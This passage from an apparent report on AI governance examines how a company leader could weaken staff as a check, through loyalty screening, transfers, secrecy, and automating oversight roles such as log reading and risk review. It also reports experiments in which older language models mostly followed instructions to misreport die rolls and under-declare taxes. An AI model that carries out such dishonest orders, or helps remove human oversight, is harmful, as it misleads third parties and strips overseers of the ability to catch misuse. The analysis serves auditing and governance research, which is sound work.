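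Köbis and colleagues then added warnings for the models. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, and the strongest banned misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the system instructions, which set a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The other three models mostly went on cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. In the tax game, the milder warnings also worked on most models when they came at the end.

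A ban like this works only if somebody foresees the misconduct and adds the ban to the order. A company might add one to stop junior employees from misusing its AI, but a chief executive who wants the misconduct can leave the ban out. Staff could prevent this only if they controlled the models' instructions and the chief executive could not change those instructions alone.

### How delegating changes the person in charge

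Köbis and colleagues also measured how honest people were when they used a machine. In one experiment with 597 people playing the dice game, about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a program, such as "if the die shows a two, report a six", about 50% when they trained the program by choosing a set of examples, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in an experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate.

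So people cheated most when they did not have to spell out the cheating. A chief executive who wants twenty employees to slant a model's advice to government customers has to tell them explicitly, and each of them can repeat the order to a regulator. An AI system told to "increase support for our position" might produce much the same advice, and the chief executive could claim never to have asked for anything improper.

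People were not always more willing to cheat through a machine than through another person. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language for the dice game, they asked human and AI agents to cheat about equally often. In the tax game, they intended AI agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, 82.9% on average compared with 85.0%.

In another study, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A leader could similarly test several AI models for obedience and keep the one that objects least. That would be much easier than finding a loyal research director, because the leader could test a model a thousand times without telling anyone.

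All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their compliance rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper from November, still cites the comparison as evidence that machines are more willing than people to follow unethical instructions. Newer models may refuse more often, since developers now write detailed rules about refusal, and Claude kept raising a safety concern in the simulation mentioned earlier. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. A company's leaders can also retrain a model that refuses, which none of the participants could do.

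### From strangers to colleagues

Human agents in the dice game risked only a little money by refusing. An AI company employee may risk a career and $2 million of equity, so a refusal rate of 60% or more is probably much too optimistic for a company. Milgram's results also suggest a lower rate, since most people in the standard version obeyed an order that seemed to cause terrible pain, even though the experimenter could not dismiss them or cut their pay.

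Other differences make employees more likely to refuse than the volunteers were. Milgram's volunteers had to decide within moments, with the experimenter watching. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, only about a third as many obeyed to the end. An employee can go home, talk to a lawyer and refuse by email the next morning. Lying about a die roll costs a researcher only a few cents, so people who would do that might still refuse to help release a model that could kill someone.

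Employees also usually believe in their company's work. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a leading theory that Milgram's volunteers continued because they thought they were serving a good cause, science. If so, a leader might get more obedience from staff who think humanity's future depends on their company winning the AI race. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt the theory, partly because people in another study obeyed just as often when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test.

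Companies could collect better evidence from their own staff. Many already send employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks on them. An outside evaluator could send staff a mildly improper order, divide the work in some teams but not in others, and compare how many people in each group refused or reported the order. The evaluator would have to keep those people's names from the company's leaders, who could otherwise use the test to find out which employees refuse such orders.

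## Loyalty screening, rotation and need-to-know rules in governments, armies and AI companies

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who can refuse an order and go home, soldiers and civil servants may lose their careers if they refuse, and their rulers have long experience of keeping them obedient. In Argentina's last dictatorship, officers whose careers had stalled were especially likely to join the secret police. Indian politicians transfer officials they can't dismiss, and many rulers set one armed force against another. AI companies also vet their staff and limit what each person knows, but the public evidence is mostly about guarding against spies and competitors, not ensuring loyalty to a chief executive.

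### Why a stalled career can make people obedient

Argentina's armed forces ruled the country from 1976 to 1983. Their secret police unit, Intelligence Battalion 601, spied on suspected opponents and kidnapped them, and most of those it kidnapped were tortured and eventually killed. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied which army officers did this work, using the records of 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these officers, 152 served in the battalion.

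Officers who had done badly at the academy were more likely to join the battalion. A typical infantry officer who came top of the class had an estimated 2.5% chance of joining, compared with 9% for one who came bottom.

The army forced officers to retire if it passed them over for promotion too often. Graduates with poor records rarely got the advanced training that senior posts required, so many of them could expect their careers to end early. The battalion gave them another route to promotion. Officers with good prospects had little reason to take on such grim work, so the weaker ones faced less competition and could show the regime how much they would do for it. Those who joined stayed in the army about 16 months longer than similar officers who didn't, and retired at higher ranks.

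Economists have used models of loyalty and competence to explain why a ruler might want mediocre subordinates, and Scharpf and Gläßel add a reason such people might seek the job.

The pattern is clear, but grades explain only a small part of who joined. More than nine in ten of the worst graduates never served in the battalion. Officers could ask for a posting, but the general staff decided, and the records don't show who applied. The pattern could therefore come from weak officers' ambition, the generals' preferences or both. Weak students may also have had fewer scruples, although the rewards suggest that ambition played a part.

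An AI company's leader could get similar obedience without asking staff about their loyalty. Suppose an engineer earns $800,000 a year and could earn $700,000 elsewhere, so dismissal would cost the engineer about $100,000 a year. AI then takes over the engineer's speciality, and the best outside offer falls to $150,000. Dismissal would now cost $650,000 a year. If the chief executive offers the engineer a job reading the AI agents' logs at the old salary, the engineer has a strong financial reason not to report anything awkward for the chief executive. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the offer was meant to secure obedience or to be kind to a long-serving employee.

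Few jobs at an AI company are as unpleasant as secret police work, though. Scharpf and Gläßel expect their pattern to be weaker where the work is less unpleasant, because able people will also want it.

### An essay question about the president's policies

The United States has recently come closer to asking people about their loyalty. In May 2025 the White House and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies to add four essay questions to civil service job applications. One asks applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Three unions sued over this question, which they call the "Loyalty Question" in their complaint, published by Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group that represents them. According to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo,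 2026), more than 70,000 job postings have included it.

The question is easy to cheat as a test of loyalty, because anyone who wants the job can praise an executive order. An Argentine officer who spent three years in the secret police gave his superiors much more convincing evidence of his loyalty. The question can still change who gets hired, even if nobody reads the answers, because people who dislike the president may decide not to apply.

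The government's lawyers argued in December 2025 that no evidence showed the question hurt an applicant's chances, according to Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al*. They may have been right, but such evidence would be hard to find, because rejected applicants rarely learn why someone else got the job and people who never applied don't appear in the figures.

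On 11 September 2026 a federal judge in Boston, George O'Toole, blocked the question while the case continues. He thought the unions would probably succeed in showing that it violates the right to free speech, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the three unions. But he found he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*).

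The unions rely partly on Supreme Court decisions that limit political patronage in government jobs. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor* lists these decisions, which restrict governments, not private employers. The Constitution therefore doesn't prevent an AI company from asking applicants how they would advance the chief executive's priorities. Many companies ask a similar question, usually to find out whether the applicant has read about the business.

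### Making officials easier to dismiss

The administration has also made some officials easier to dismiss. In February 2026 the personnel office published a rule creating *Schedule Policy/Career*, a job category for career staff who influence policy. The category could cover about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026). Agencies could remove them quickly for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives".

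In June President Trump moved the first group, close to 8,000 people, into the category (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). The director of the personnel office said they could be "removed effectively at will" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* against the rule). By August agencies were advertising more jobs of this kind, according to *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026).

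*Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* (Hunt, 2026) reports the White House's claim that the change will improve accountability. Voters choose a president partly to change policy, and they can't vote out a career official who quietly blocks a lawful policy. As written, Trump's January 2025 order on the category requires staff to carry out his policies faithfully but not to support him personally or politically.

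Critics doubt the distinction will last. *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights* (Justice Connection, 2026) argues that the rule would let agencies dismiss people for their political beliefs or perceived loyalty to the president. "Subversion" could mean sabotage, but an angry superior could also apply the word to a lawyer who keeps advising that an order is illegal. Previously, either official would have had a hearing in which someone outside the agency could judge whether the conduct was sabotage or legal advice.

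The accountability argument is good against officials who secretly obstruct lawful policies. It doesn't justify removing the independent hearing, since a government with evidence of sabotage could present it there. Slow hearings are a problem, but the government could speed them up.

In late 2026, unions and other groups were still challenging the rule in court, and its future was uncertain. Justice Connection filed its brief in one of these cases in October. Reclassifying fewer people than expected may help the government, because opponents had stressed how many people the rule would affect, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* pointed out.

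The administration has also dismissed some officials without using the new category, claiming that Article II of the Constitution gives the president that power. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled in New York that such dismissals violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner). A court in Virginia sided with another dismissed official on two claims and with the government on a third (Justia, *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*). *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (Chuzi, 2026) argues that the rulings should help other career staff who received similar letters, though Chuzi represents some of them. The two rulings may not settle the question, because a full federal appeals court agreed in June to hear another challenge, which Wagner called a rare move.

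Most employees of American AI companies have never had the protection that these officials are fighting to keep. Their employers can usually dismiss them for any reason that isn't specifically illegal. Top researchers have been protected by being hard to replace. The argument about voters doesn't apply to chief executives, because they aren't elected. Shareholders and directors can reasonably expect staff to carry out lawful decisions, but that is also a reason for staff to tell directors when the chief executive is hiding something from the board.

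### Transfers in the Indian civil service

Indian politicians, like the American administration, face limits on firing officials. They can't fire members of the Indian Administrative Service, which supplies many of the country's most senior officials, while the American administration is trying to escape its limits. Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, found that Indian politicians instead control these officials by transferring them often between posts that differ greatly in importance. An officer who displeases a chief minister, the head of a state government, might be moved from running a large district to a department where little happens, at the same rank and pay.

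In a companion paper, *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?*, Iyer and Mani (2007) found that transfers rose significantly in election years. The monthly figures suggest that the incoming government was more likely to have caused the rise than outgoing politicians trying to influence the vote. New chief ministers seem to want to choose who holds important posts.

Highly skilled officers faced fewer political transfers, and the importance of their posts varied less. Officers could also advance through caste, since those from the same caste as the ruling party's supporters were more likely to get important posts. An early version of the research found fewer transfers where local politicians belonged to the chief minister's party. A chief minister with allies in a district may have less need for a friendly official there.

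A new government may have good reasons to move officials, such as wanting an irrigation expert to run an irrigation programme or suspecting the previous government's favourites of corruption. Tamil Nadu described its transfer of 55 officers in June 2025 as performance-driven, according to CUTS's *Governance Shuffle*. Rajasthan moved 62 in the same month. An outsider who sees only the list of names can't easily tell a sensible reorganisation from a purge.

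Transfers would suit an AI company's leader better than dismissals in some ways. An objector who is transferred keeps the same salary and their equity keeps vesting, so they have little to complain about in court and a strong reason to stay quiet. Suppose two of the twenty remaining employees would refuse to release a dangerous model, and three posts carry the power to block a release. If the company filled these posts at random, the chance that at least one of them went to a refuser would be about 28%. A leader who correctly suspects who the two are can cut that to zero by giving them other posts, without dismissing anyone.

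Moving staff between posts would often be impractical at present, because an accountant can't do a security engineer's job. If AI supplies most of the expertise, more people will be able to fill each post and leaders will be freer to move them. The researchers whom the company most needs would probably avoid being moved, as the most skilled Indian officers did. Rotation reduced bribery in the laboratory, but a computer chose the pairs at random, so nobody could arrange them to suit their own interests.

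### Setting armed forces against each other

Some rulers worry more about the whole army than about individual officials. They may create a presidential guard, an armed police force or a militia that doesn't answer to the army's commanders and can fight the army if it moves against the ruler. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested whether counterbalancing works, using data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. This was mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist the coup, rather than because plotters in separate forces couldn't easily coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect the new rulers to disband it.

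Counterbalancing is dangerous for the ruler and the country. According to the summary of De Bruin's book in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), soldiers may resent the new force so much that they attempt a coup, and having several forces makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war. An earlier paper by De Bruin, described in Hamilton College's *De Bruin presents on coups and civil war*, found that counterbalancing often provoked the coups it was meant to prevent.

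A selfish ruler may still find a new guard worthwhile. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the yearly risk of losing power in a coup is 2%. If a new guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% but cuts the success rate to 20%, the ruler's risk falls to 1.2%, while the country can expect 50% more attempts.

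In a company, the closest equivalent would be a team whose members owe their position to the chief executive. They might watch the other staff and keep the systems running if everyone else walked out. De Bruin's findings suggest that such a team would protect a leader mainly by taking the leader's side, and less by stopping the other staff from talking to each other. The company's researchers might also see the team as a threat and go to the board sooner than they had planned. A board could use the same idea against a chief executive by keeping a security team that reports only to the board.

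The analogy with coups works for a staff revolt but not for whistleblowing, because a coup needs many armed people to act together, whereas a single accountant can go to a regulator. A leader worried about whistleblowers would benefit more from a need-to-know rule.

### What workers on the Manhattan Project knew

The project that built the first atomic bombs employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, wanted each of them to know only what their own job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned dials on control panels to keep the needles in the right range. Most of them learned from the news in August 1945 that they had been separating uranium for a bomb.

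The women at the control panels could have refused to work for many reasons, such as the pay or the secrecy, but they couldn't object to the bomb because they didn't know about it.

Scientists who did know could object, and some did. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Secrecy rules required them to send it through the project's own channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason, so his resignation gave them no warning.

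Nobody can say how many others would have objected if they had known. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. Many people at Oak Ridge would presumably have agreed, but Gallup asked when the bombings seemed to have ended the war, which nobody could have known beforehand.

The secrecy had a serious purpose. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, let its scientists discuss their work with other teams, against Groves's wishes. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

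Staff at an AI company know that they are building AI, so a need-to-know rule would hide narrower facts, such as what a set of training data is for. Hiding those facts could be enough to weaken staff as a check, without anyone making threats. If twenty people work on a plan and each person who understands it has a 2% chance of objecting, dividing the work so that only three understand it cuts the chance of any objection from 33% to about 6%.

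### Vetting and secrecy at AI companies

AI companies have good reason to worry about spies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing secrets about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported that year that Google, OpenAI and others had tightened their vetting of staff and applicants because of Chinese espionage. Such vetting becomes loyalty screening only if the company also uses it to identify people who would refuse an order from the chief executive.

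Some companies also keep projects secret from their own staff. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees on the project that led to its o1 model had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. This makes sense for a company whose staff often move to competitors, but it gives everyone else less chance to spot a problem. A company can keep a project secret from most employees and still include a few whose job is to object and who are free to do so, such as safety staff who can go to the board. It would be useful to know whether secret projects include such people.

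Anthropic says it requires two people to authorise some sensitive operations on its models' weights. This stops a lone spy, but it may even strengthen staff as a check, because it could also stop a chief executive who has persuaded only one engineer.

Companies also hire for commitment to a mission. According to MIT Technology Review, in 2020 OpenAI judged employees partly by how well they had absorbed its charter, which sets out its principles for developing AI. Such a test can serve a leader, because people who think only their company can be trusted with powerful AI may forgive its leaders a lot. But it can also work against a leader, because employees who take the charter seriously have a standard by which to judge the chief executive, and a reason to leave or object if the chief executive abandons it.

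In August 2026 Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he was worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. The claim comes from one unnamed source. If it is accurate, he was not looking for the most obedient staff, because people who care mainly about their equity are easier for a leader to control.

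"Loyalty" in the Axios article mostly means staying at a company, and leaders were having trouble keeping their researchers. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year. Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Leaders who can't persuade their best researchers to stay are poorly placed to demand obedience from them. Axios reported that some of those researchers expect this to change, because they fear they will have less bargaining power once AI does more of the research.

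There is much less evidence that AI companies choose staff for personal loyalty to a chief executive. The public accounts of vetting, secret projects and hiring for mission don't describe this practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that an OpenAI lawyer asked about his loyalty, but to the company rather than to its chief executive.

A closer example comes from SpaceX, before it became an AI developer. In 2022 it dismissed several employees who had organised an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured to sign and had distracted them from their work. Even if that is true, the dismissals gave the remaining staff reason to think they could lose their jobs for criticising Musk.

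The lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that loyalty screening is rare. Promotion meetings are private, and a leader who rejects a candidate for being too independent will probably say that someone else was a better fit.

### What leaders lose

Leaders who use these tools usually get worse work. Scharpf and Gläßel note that poorly qualified secret police lack the skill to identify a regime's real enemies, so more innocent people suffer. According to CUTS, mass transfers of officials in India interrupt work on infrastructure, health and welfare. An official who expects to move again within a year also has little reason to learn much about a district.

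The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed calculations at Los Alamos. The army had sent clever young technicians to work on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers were for. Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, and they became so interested that they invented better methods and worked through the night. By his account, the group had finished three problems in the nine months before this and finished nine in the three months after, which is nine times as fast. They had also gained experience and reorganised the work, so the explanation doesn't account for all of the improvement.

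Feynman also described a more dangerous case, in which workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction that might kill them. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. The workers couldn't warn Groves about it because he had kept them from learning about the bomb.

Leaders can limit the damage by using these tools on only a few posts. Argentina's generals kept most of their best officers in the regular army. A chief executive could likewise put compliant people in charge of approving releases and reading logs, and leave the talented researchers alone. The company might perform almost as well, at least until it had a problem that a better log reader would have caught.

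AI could also make secrecy less of a hindrance to work. Agents can pass information between teams whose human members know nothing of each other's work, so a company might get most of the benefit of Feynman's explanation without explaining anything to anyone. But the leader would still depend on people to notice when the agents were wrong. If one team removed a limit on the agents' internet access, and a need-to-know rule kept this from the person who reads the logs, that person might mistake unusual traffic for an ordinary test and see no reason to alert the chief executive.

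## Automating the posts most likely to resist

Vetting, transfers and secrecy all leave a person in the post who might still object. A leader can avoid that risk by giving the work to a machine. Factory owners tried this with troublesome workers two centuries ago. Some plainly wanted machines for that purpose, but the workers often kept more power than the owners had hoped.

### The self-acting mule

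The spinning mule was a machine that drew out cotton fibres and twisted them into yarn. In the English mills of the early 1820s, well-paid men called spinners worked it by hand. They often went on strike when trade was good, and when they stopped work, everybody else in the mill stopped too.

*Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles*, a Victorian life of the inventor, describes how mill owners responded to a long strike in 1824 by seeking a spinning mule that ran by itself, so that they would depend less on their most "refractory" workmen. Three of them asked Roberts, a Manchester engineer, to build one. He told them he knew nothing about cotton spinning and agreed to try only on their third visit. He built the machine after four months' study and patented it in 1825. According to Smiles, it needed only a few boys and girls to watch it and mend broken threads.

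MacKenzie warns in *Marx and the Machine* against taking stories like this one at face value. People at the time widely believed that strikes caused inventions, but that doesn't prove they did. But MacKenzie also cites Tine Bruland, who re-examined the evidence in 1982 and concluded that industrial conflict had helped to bring about the self-acting mule and machines for printing calico and combing wool.

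The same pattern appears across English industry. In *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, Aurich and Dittmar (2023) compared more than 500 reports of strikes in The Times between 1790 and 1849 with patents in each industry. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2% more patents in that industry that year, or 2.3% more in textiles. The link in textiles became much stronger after Parliament legalised unions in 1824. It held when they accounted for wages and output, which suggests that employers were responding to the conflict itself and not just to the price of labour. But strikes were not linked to textile patents in the top 5% by quality.

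The owners still depended on skilled men after the new mule arrived. The economist William Lazonick found in 1979 that men continued to run the mules as "minders" and kept much of their power, including authority over their young assistants. The owners had a reason to accept this, because a minder who kept the boys working saved them the cost of a supervisor. However, Aurich and Dittmar note that the machine brought in lower-paid jobs and that wages on the old hand mules fell.

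An engineer who supervises a hundred AI agents is in some ways like a minder. The company needs far fewer engineers than before, but it may depend heavily on the ones it keeps.

The clearest case of an employer using machines to break a union comes from Chicago in the 1880s. Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his farm machinery factory, where skilled moulders were strongly unionised. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone. MacKenzie takes this account from Langdon Winner, who relied on Robert Ozanne's history of the company's labour relations. McCormick may have expected better castings at first, but that wouldn't explain why he kept the machines for three years. A leader who is worried enough about resistance may therefore automate a post even when the machine does the job badly.

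### Machine tools and the people who ran them

In 1946 and 1947 engineers at General Electric and a few smaller firms found a way to automate the machine tools that cut metal into parts. A machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape then made identical copies. The engineers called this record-playback. In a rival method, numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the blueprint into a long list of numbers that drove the machine, without using the machinist's skill. Large manufacturers chose numerical control, and record-playback soon disappeared.

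Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from machinists. General Electric had just been through the biggest strike in its history, led by machinists. An engineer had worked on both numerical control and record-playback, in which a machine repeated a machinist's recorded movements. He told Noble that numerical control gave management control of the process, and asked why management shouldn't have it. Two managers at a plant in Connecticut gave Noble technical reasons why machine operators couldn't write their own programs. After he answered each one, they admitted that they simply didn't want operators to write them.

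Noble also gave reasons unrelated to control. Some aircraft parts were too complex for record-playback, and numerical control promised bigger savings on templates and fixtures. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million developing and spreading the technology, and paid for more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories. With that much public money available, managers who trusted their machinists completely might have made the same choice. Noble's interviews show that some managers wanted control, but they don't show that the technology would have developed differently if those managers hadn't.

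The machinists kept a good deal of control anyway. Their machines had a dial for slowing the cutting speed, and in many shops the operators all set it to 70% or 80% of what the programmer had intended. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, but then the operators couldn't make the adjustments needed to produce usable parts.

How much control workers kept also depended on their bargaining power. At a General Electric plant in Massachusetts, operators weren't allowed to edit the programs on a newer kind of computerised machine. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators with the same kind of machine rewrote the programs as they liked. Their powerful union had hired its own computer scientists to study the technology and won a formal say in how the company introduced it.

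Noble's later book on the subject, *Forces of Production*, divided readers, and Kuttner and Fallows both criticised it in an exchange in The New York Review of Books. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, wrote that the large aerospace plants Noble had studied held fewer than 10% of the machines, and that in small workshops the technology made work more skilled. Fallows admired the history but doubted that automation almost always oppresses workers. These are good objections to a general law about automation, but they do little to weaken the evidence about what managers at the large plants wanted.

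*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that the industries most exposed to computerized machine tools between 1970 and 2010 cut production jobs, but that union members were shielded from the losses. This suggests that organised workers could protect themselves. Apart from Google DeepMind's staff in Britain, almost no staff at leading AI companies have a union.

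### Jobs that pay more than the market rate

An employer can also end up automating the jobs of the workers best able to resist without thinking about resistance, because those workers are expensive. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies jobs that pay people more than they could earn elsewhere. Workers may get this premium because they have a union, a licence keeps competitors out, or the employer pays extra to make them work harder.

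Suppose a job pays $135,000, the person doing it could earn $100,000 elsewhere, and a machine could do it for $120,000. The company saves $15,000 by buying the machine. The economy loses $20,000, because it spends $120,000 to free a worker whose labour is worth $100,000 in another job. If the company had paid only the market rate of $100,000, it would have kept the worker. Companies therefore have a special incentive to automate jobs that pay above the market rate, even when the machine adds nothing to productivity.

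Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on American data from 1980 to 2016. Among workers of similar age, sex, education and ethnicity, automation reduced wages most for those between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, who were the most likely to have been paid a premium. It also moved groups exposed to it out of industries and occupations that paid unusually well. On average, the jobs people lost had paid about 35% more than those workers could earn elsewhere. Automation saved enough to raise productivity by 3% over the period, but its concentration on these jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain.

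In *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu said that many managers might be happy to lose 1% of productivity if profits went up. But the study measured wages and didn't measure why companies automated. They may have automated welding because robots could weld, and welders may have happened to be well paid.

The argument doesn't apply directly to AI researchers either. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out high pay that reflects a rare skill, and rare skill is the main reason top researchers earn so much. The argument may fit the other remaining staff better. An accountant or a log reader with $2 million of unvested equity probably earns far more than any other employer would offer.

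The model also shows how a leader might decide whether to replace people who could object. Suppose the log reader costs the company $300,000 a year and an AI system that does the job equally well costs $350,000. A company that only wanted to save money would keep the person. A chief executive willing to give up $100,000 a year to avoid the risk of a report would choose the AI, at the shareholders' expense. As AI gets cheaper, this choice stops distinguishing honest leaders from dishonest ones, because both would replace the log reader once the system costs $50,000 a year.

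### Meta's risk reviewers

In a few recent cases, companies have automated work that restrained them. Before Meta launched a new feature on Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook, reviewers assessed whether it could invade people's privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company planned to automate up to 90% of them.

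Under Meta's plan, the team that built a product fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system assesses the risks from the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and leave complex ones to people. It also said that AI was beginning to outperform people in some policy areas and that products in the European Union would go through a separate process.

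Speed was another reason. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports a former Facebook policy executive's view that companies must use more AI to move quickly and keep quality high, because people can only do so much. She added that people must also check the AI. Another former executive warned in the same article that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

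The 90% matters less than how Meta decides which products are low-risk. If nearly all the serious problems are in the 10% of products that people still review, the company has lost very little. But a product team that wants to launch soon has a reason to give reassuring answers, and a questionnaire won't show that somebody is avoiding a subject. Allyn and Bond also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

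These reports don't show that Meta wanted to get rid of reviewers because they raised objections. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* points out that staff learned of the change soon after the company ended its fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The timing suggests that the leadership had grown impatient with restraints in general. But even a company that only wanted to work faster would have automated routine reviews.

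Meta can't drop the reviews altogether, because since 2012 an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, has required it to review the privacy risks of product changes. The agreement gives an outsider the right to ask how the AI reaches its decisions. Most AI companies' internal reviews have no such protection.

### TikTok's moderators

TikTok's moderators, who remove videos that break its rules, lost their jobs during disputes with the company. In July 2025, moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to close their department of about 150 people and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The next month, TikTok told hundreds of moderators in Britain that their jobs were at risk, shortly before staff were due to vote on unionizing. The Communication Workers Union objected to the timing, and some of the moderators later brought a legal claim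 accusing the company of union-busting.

TikTok denied this. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places, and that automated systems already took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. It had also cut hundreds of jobs in Malaysia in 2024 as it moved towards AI moderation.

In Berlin, the plan to close the department came before the strike, so the strike can't have caused it. The British timing is more suspicious, but the earlier cuts in Malaysia support TikTok's claim that it was reorganising everywhere. The public evidence doesn't prove the allegation of union-busting. It would help to know whether the company already knew about the vote when it chose the date of its British announcement.

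AI doesn't fully explain the British cuts, because TikTok planned to move some of the work to people in other European offices and at outside firms. Other AI companies could do the same. If a leader says that AI has taken over a team's work when some of it has gone to contractors with fewer legal protections, the change may have done more to make workers obedient than to make the company efficient.

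### How far AI companies have got

Leading AI companies can automate more of their work each month, but they still need people for most of it. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that publicly available models could succeed at least half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, when the answers were easy to check. The length of task they could do was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

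A model that succeeds half the time still needs somebody to catch its failures. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August also suggests that people are still needed.

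These figures describe tasks, so they don't show how many people could still object. An engineer who steers two hundred code changes a day counts towards Google's 88%, but may understand too few of them to notice one meant to deceive.

### Which posts could go first

In the company with twenty remaining staff, the log reader's job would probably be among the first to be automated. The work consists of thousands of small judgements about text, and AI can read far more logs than a person can. The company might not have to dismiss the log reader, because it could let an AI system pick the one log in a thousand that they see, and the leadership could decide what the system looks for.

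The two accountants are in a similar position. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify its accounts, but AI could match computing bills to projects without anyone else seeing the bills. The three engineers who run the computing clusters also do a lot of work whose results can be checked, and AI is best at that kind of work.

The three release approvers would be technically easy to replace, since a computer can be programmed to approve any release, but removing them would attract more attention. If the company has promised in its published safety framework that people approve releases, California's SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. The company would probably keep at least one lawyer, because courts and regulators expect to deal with a person. It also has a strong reason to keep some of its five security staff,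 because they guard the model's weights against misbehaving AI as well as spies.

The four research directors might keep their jobs longest, because AI companies still rely on people to judge which results to trust. But the company might need only one of them, and the chief executive could choose which one stays.

If this guess is right, leaders would automate the jobs of staff who might notice something wrong before the jobs of those who can block it. The approvers could still refuse to sign, but they would have less reason to, because nobody would have told them about an odd computing bill or a strange log entry.

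An honest company would probably automate these posts in much the same order, since they are the easiest to automate. An auditor would learn more from comparing similar jobs than from the order. Suppose one accountant pays suppliers and another checks what the computing budget was spent on, and AI could do either job equally well. If the company automates only the second job, it should have to explain why.

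### Would the AI obey?

A leader gains little from replacing people with AI if the AI refuses the same orders. Older models usually followed dishonest instructions in the dice game described earlier, but at least one developer now tries to train its models to refuse the orders that matter most here.

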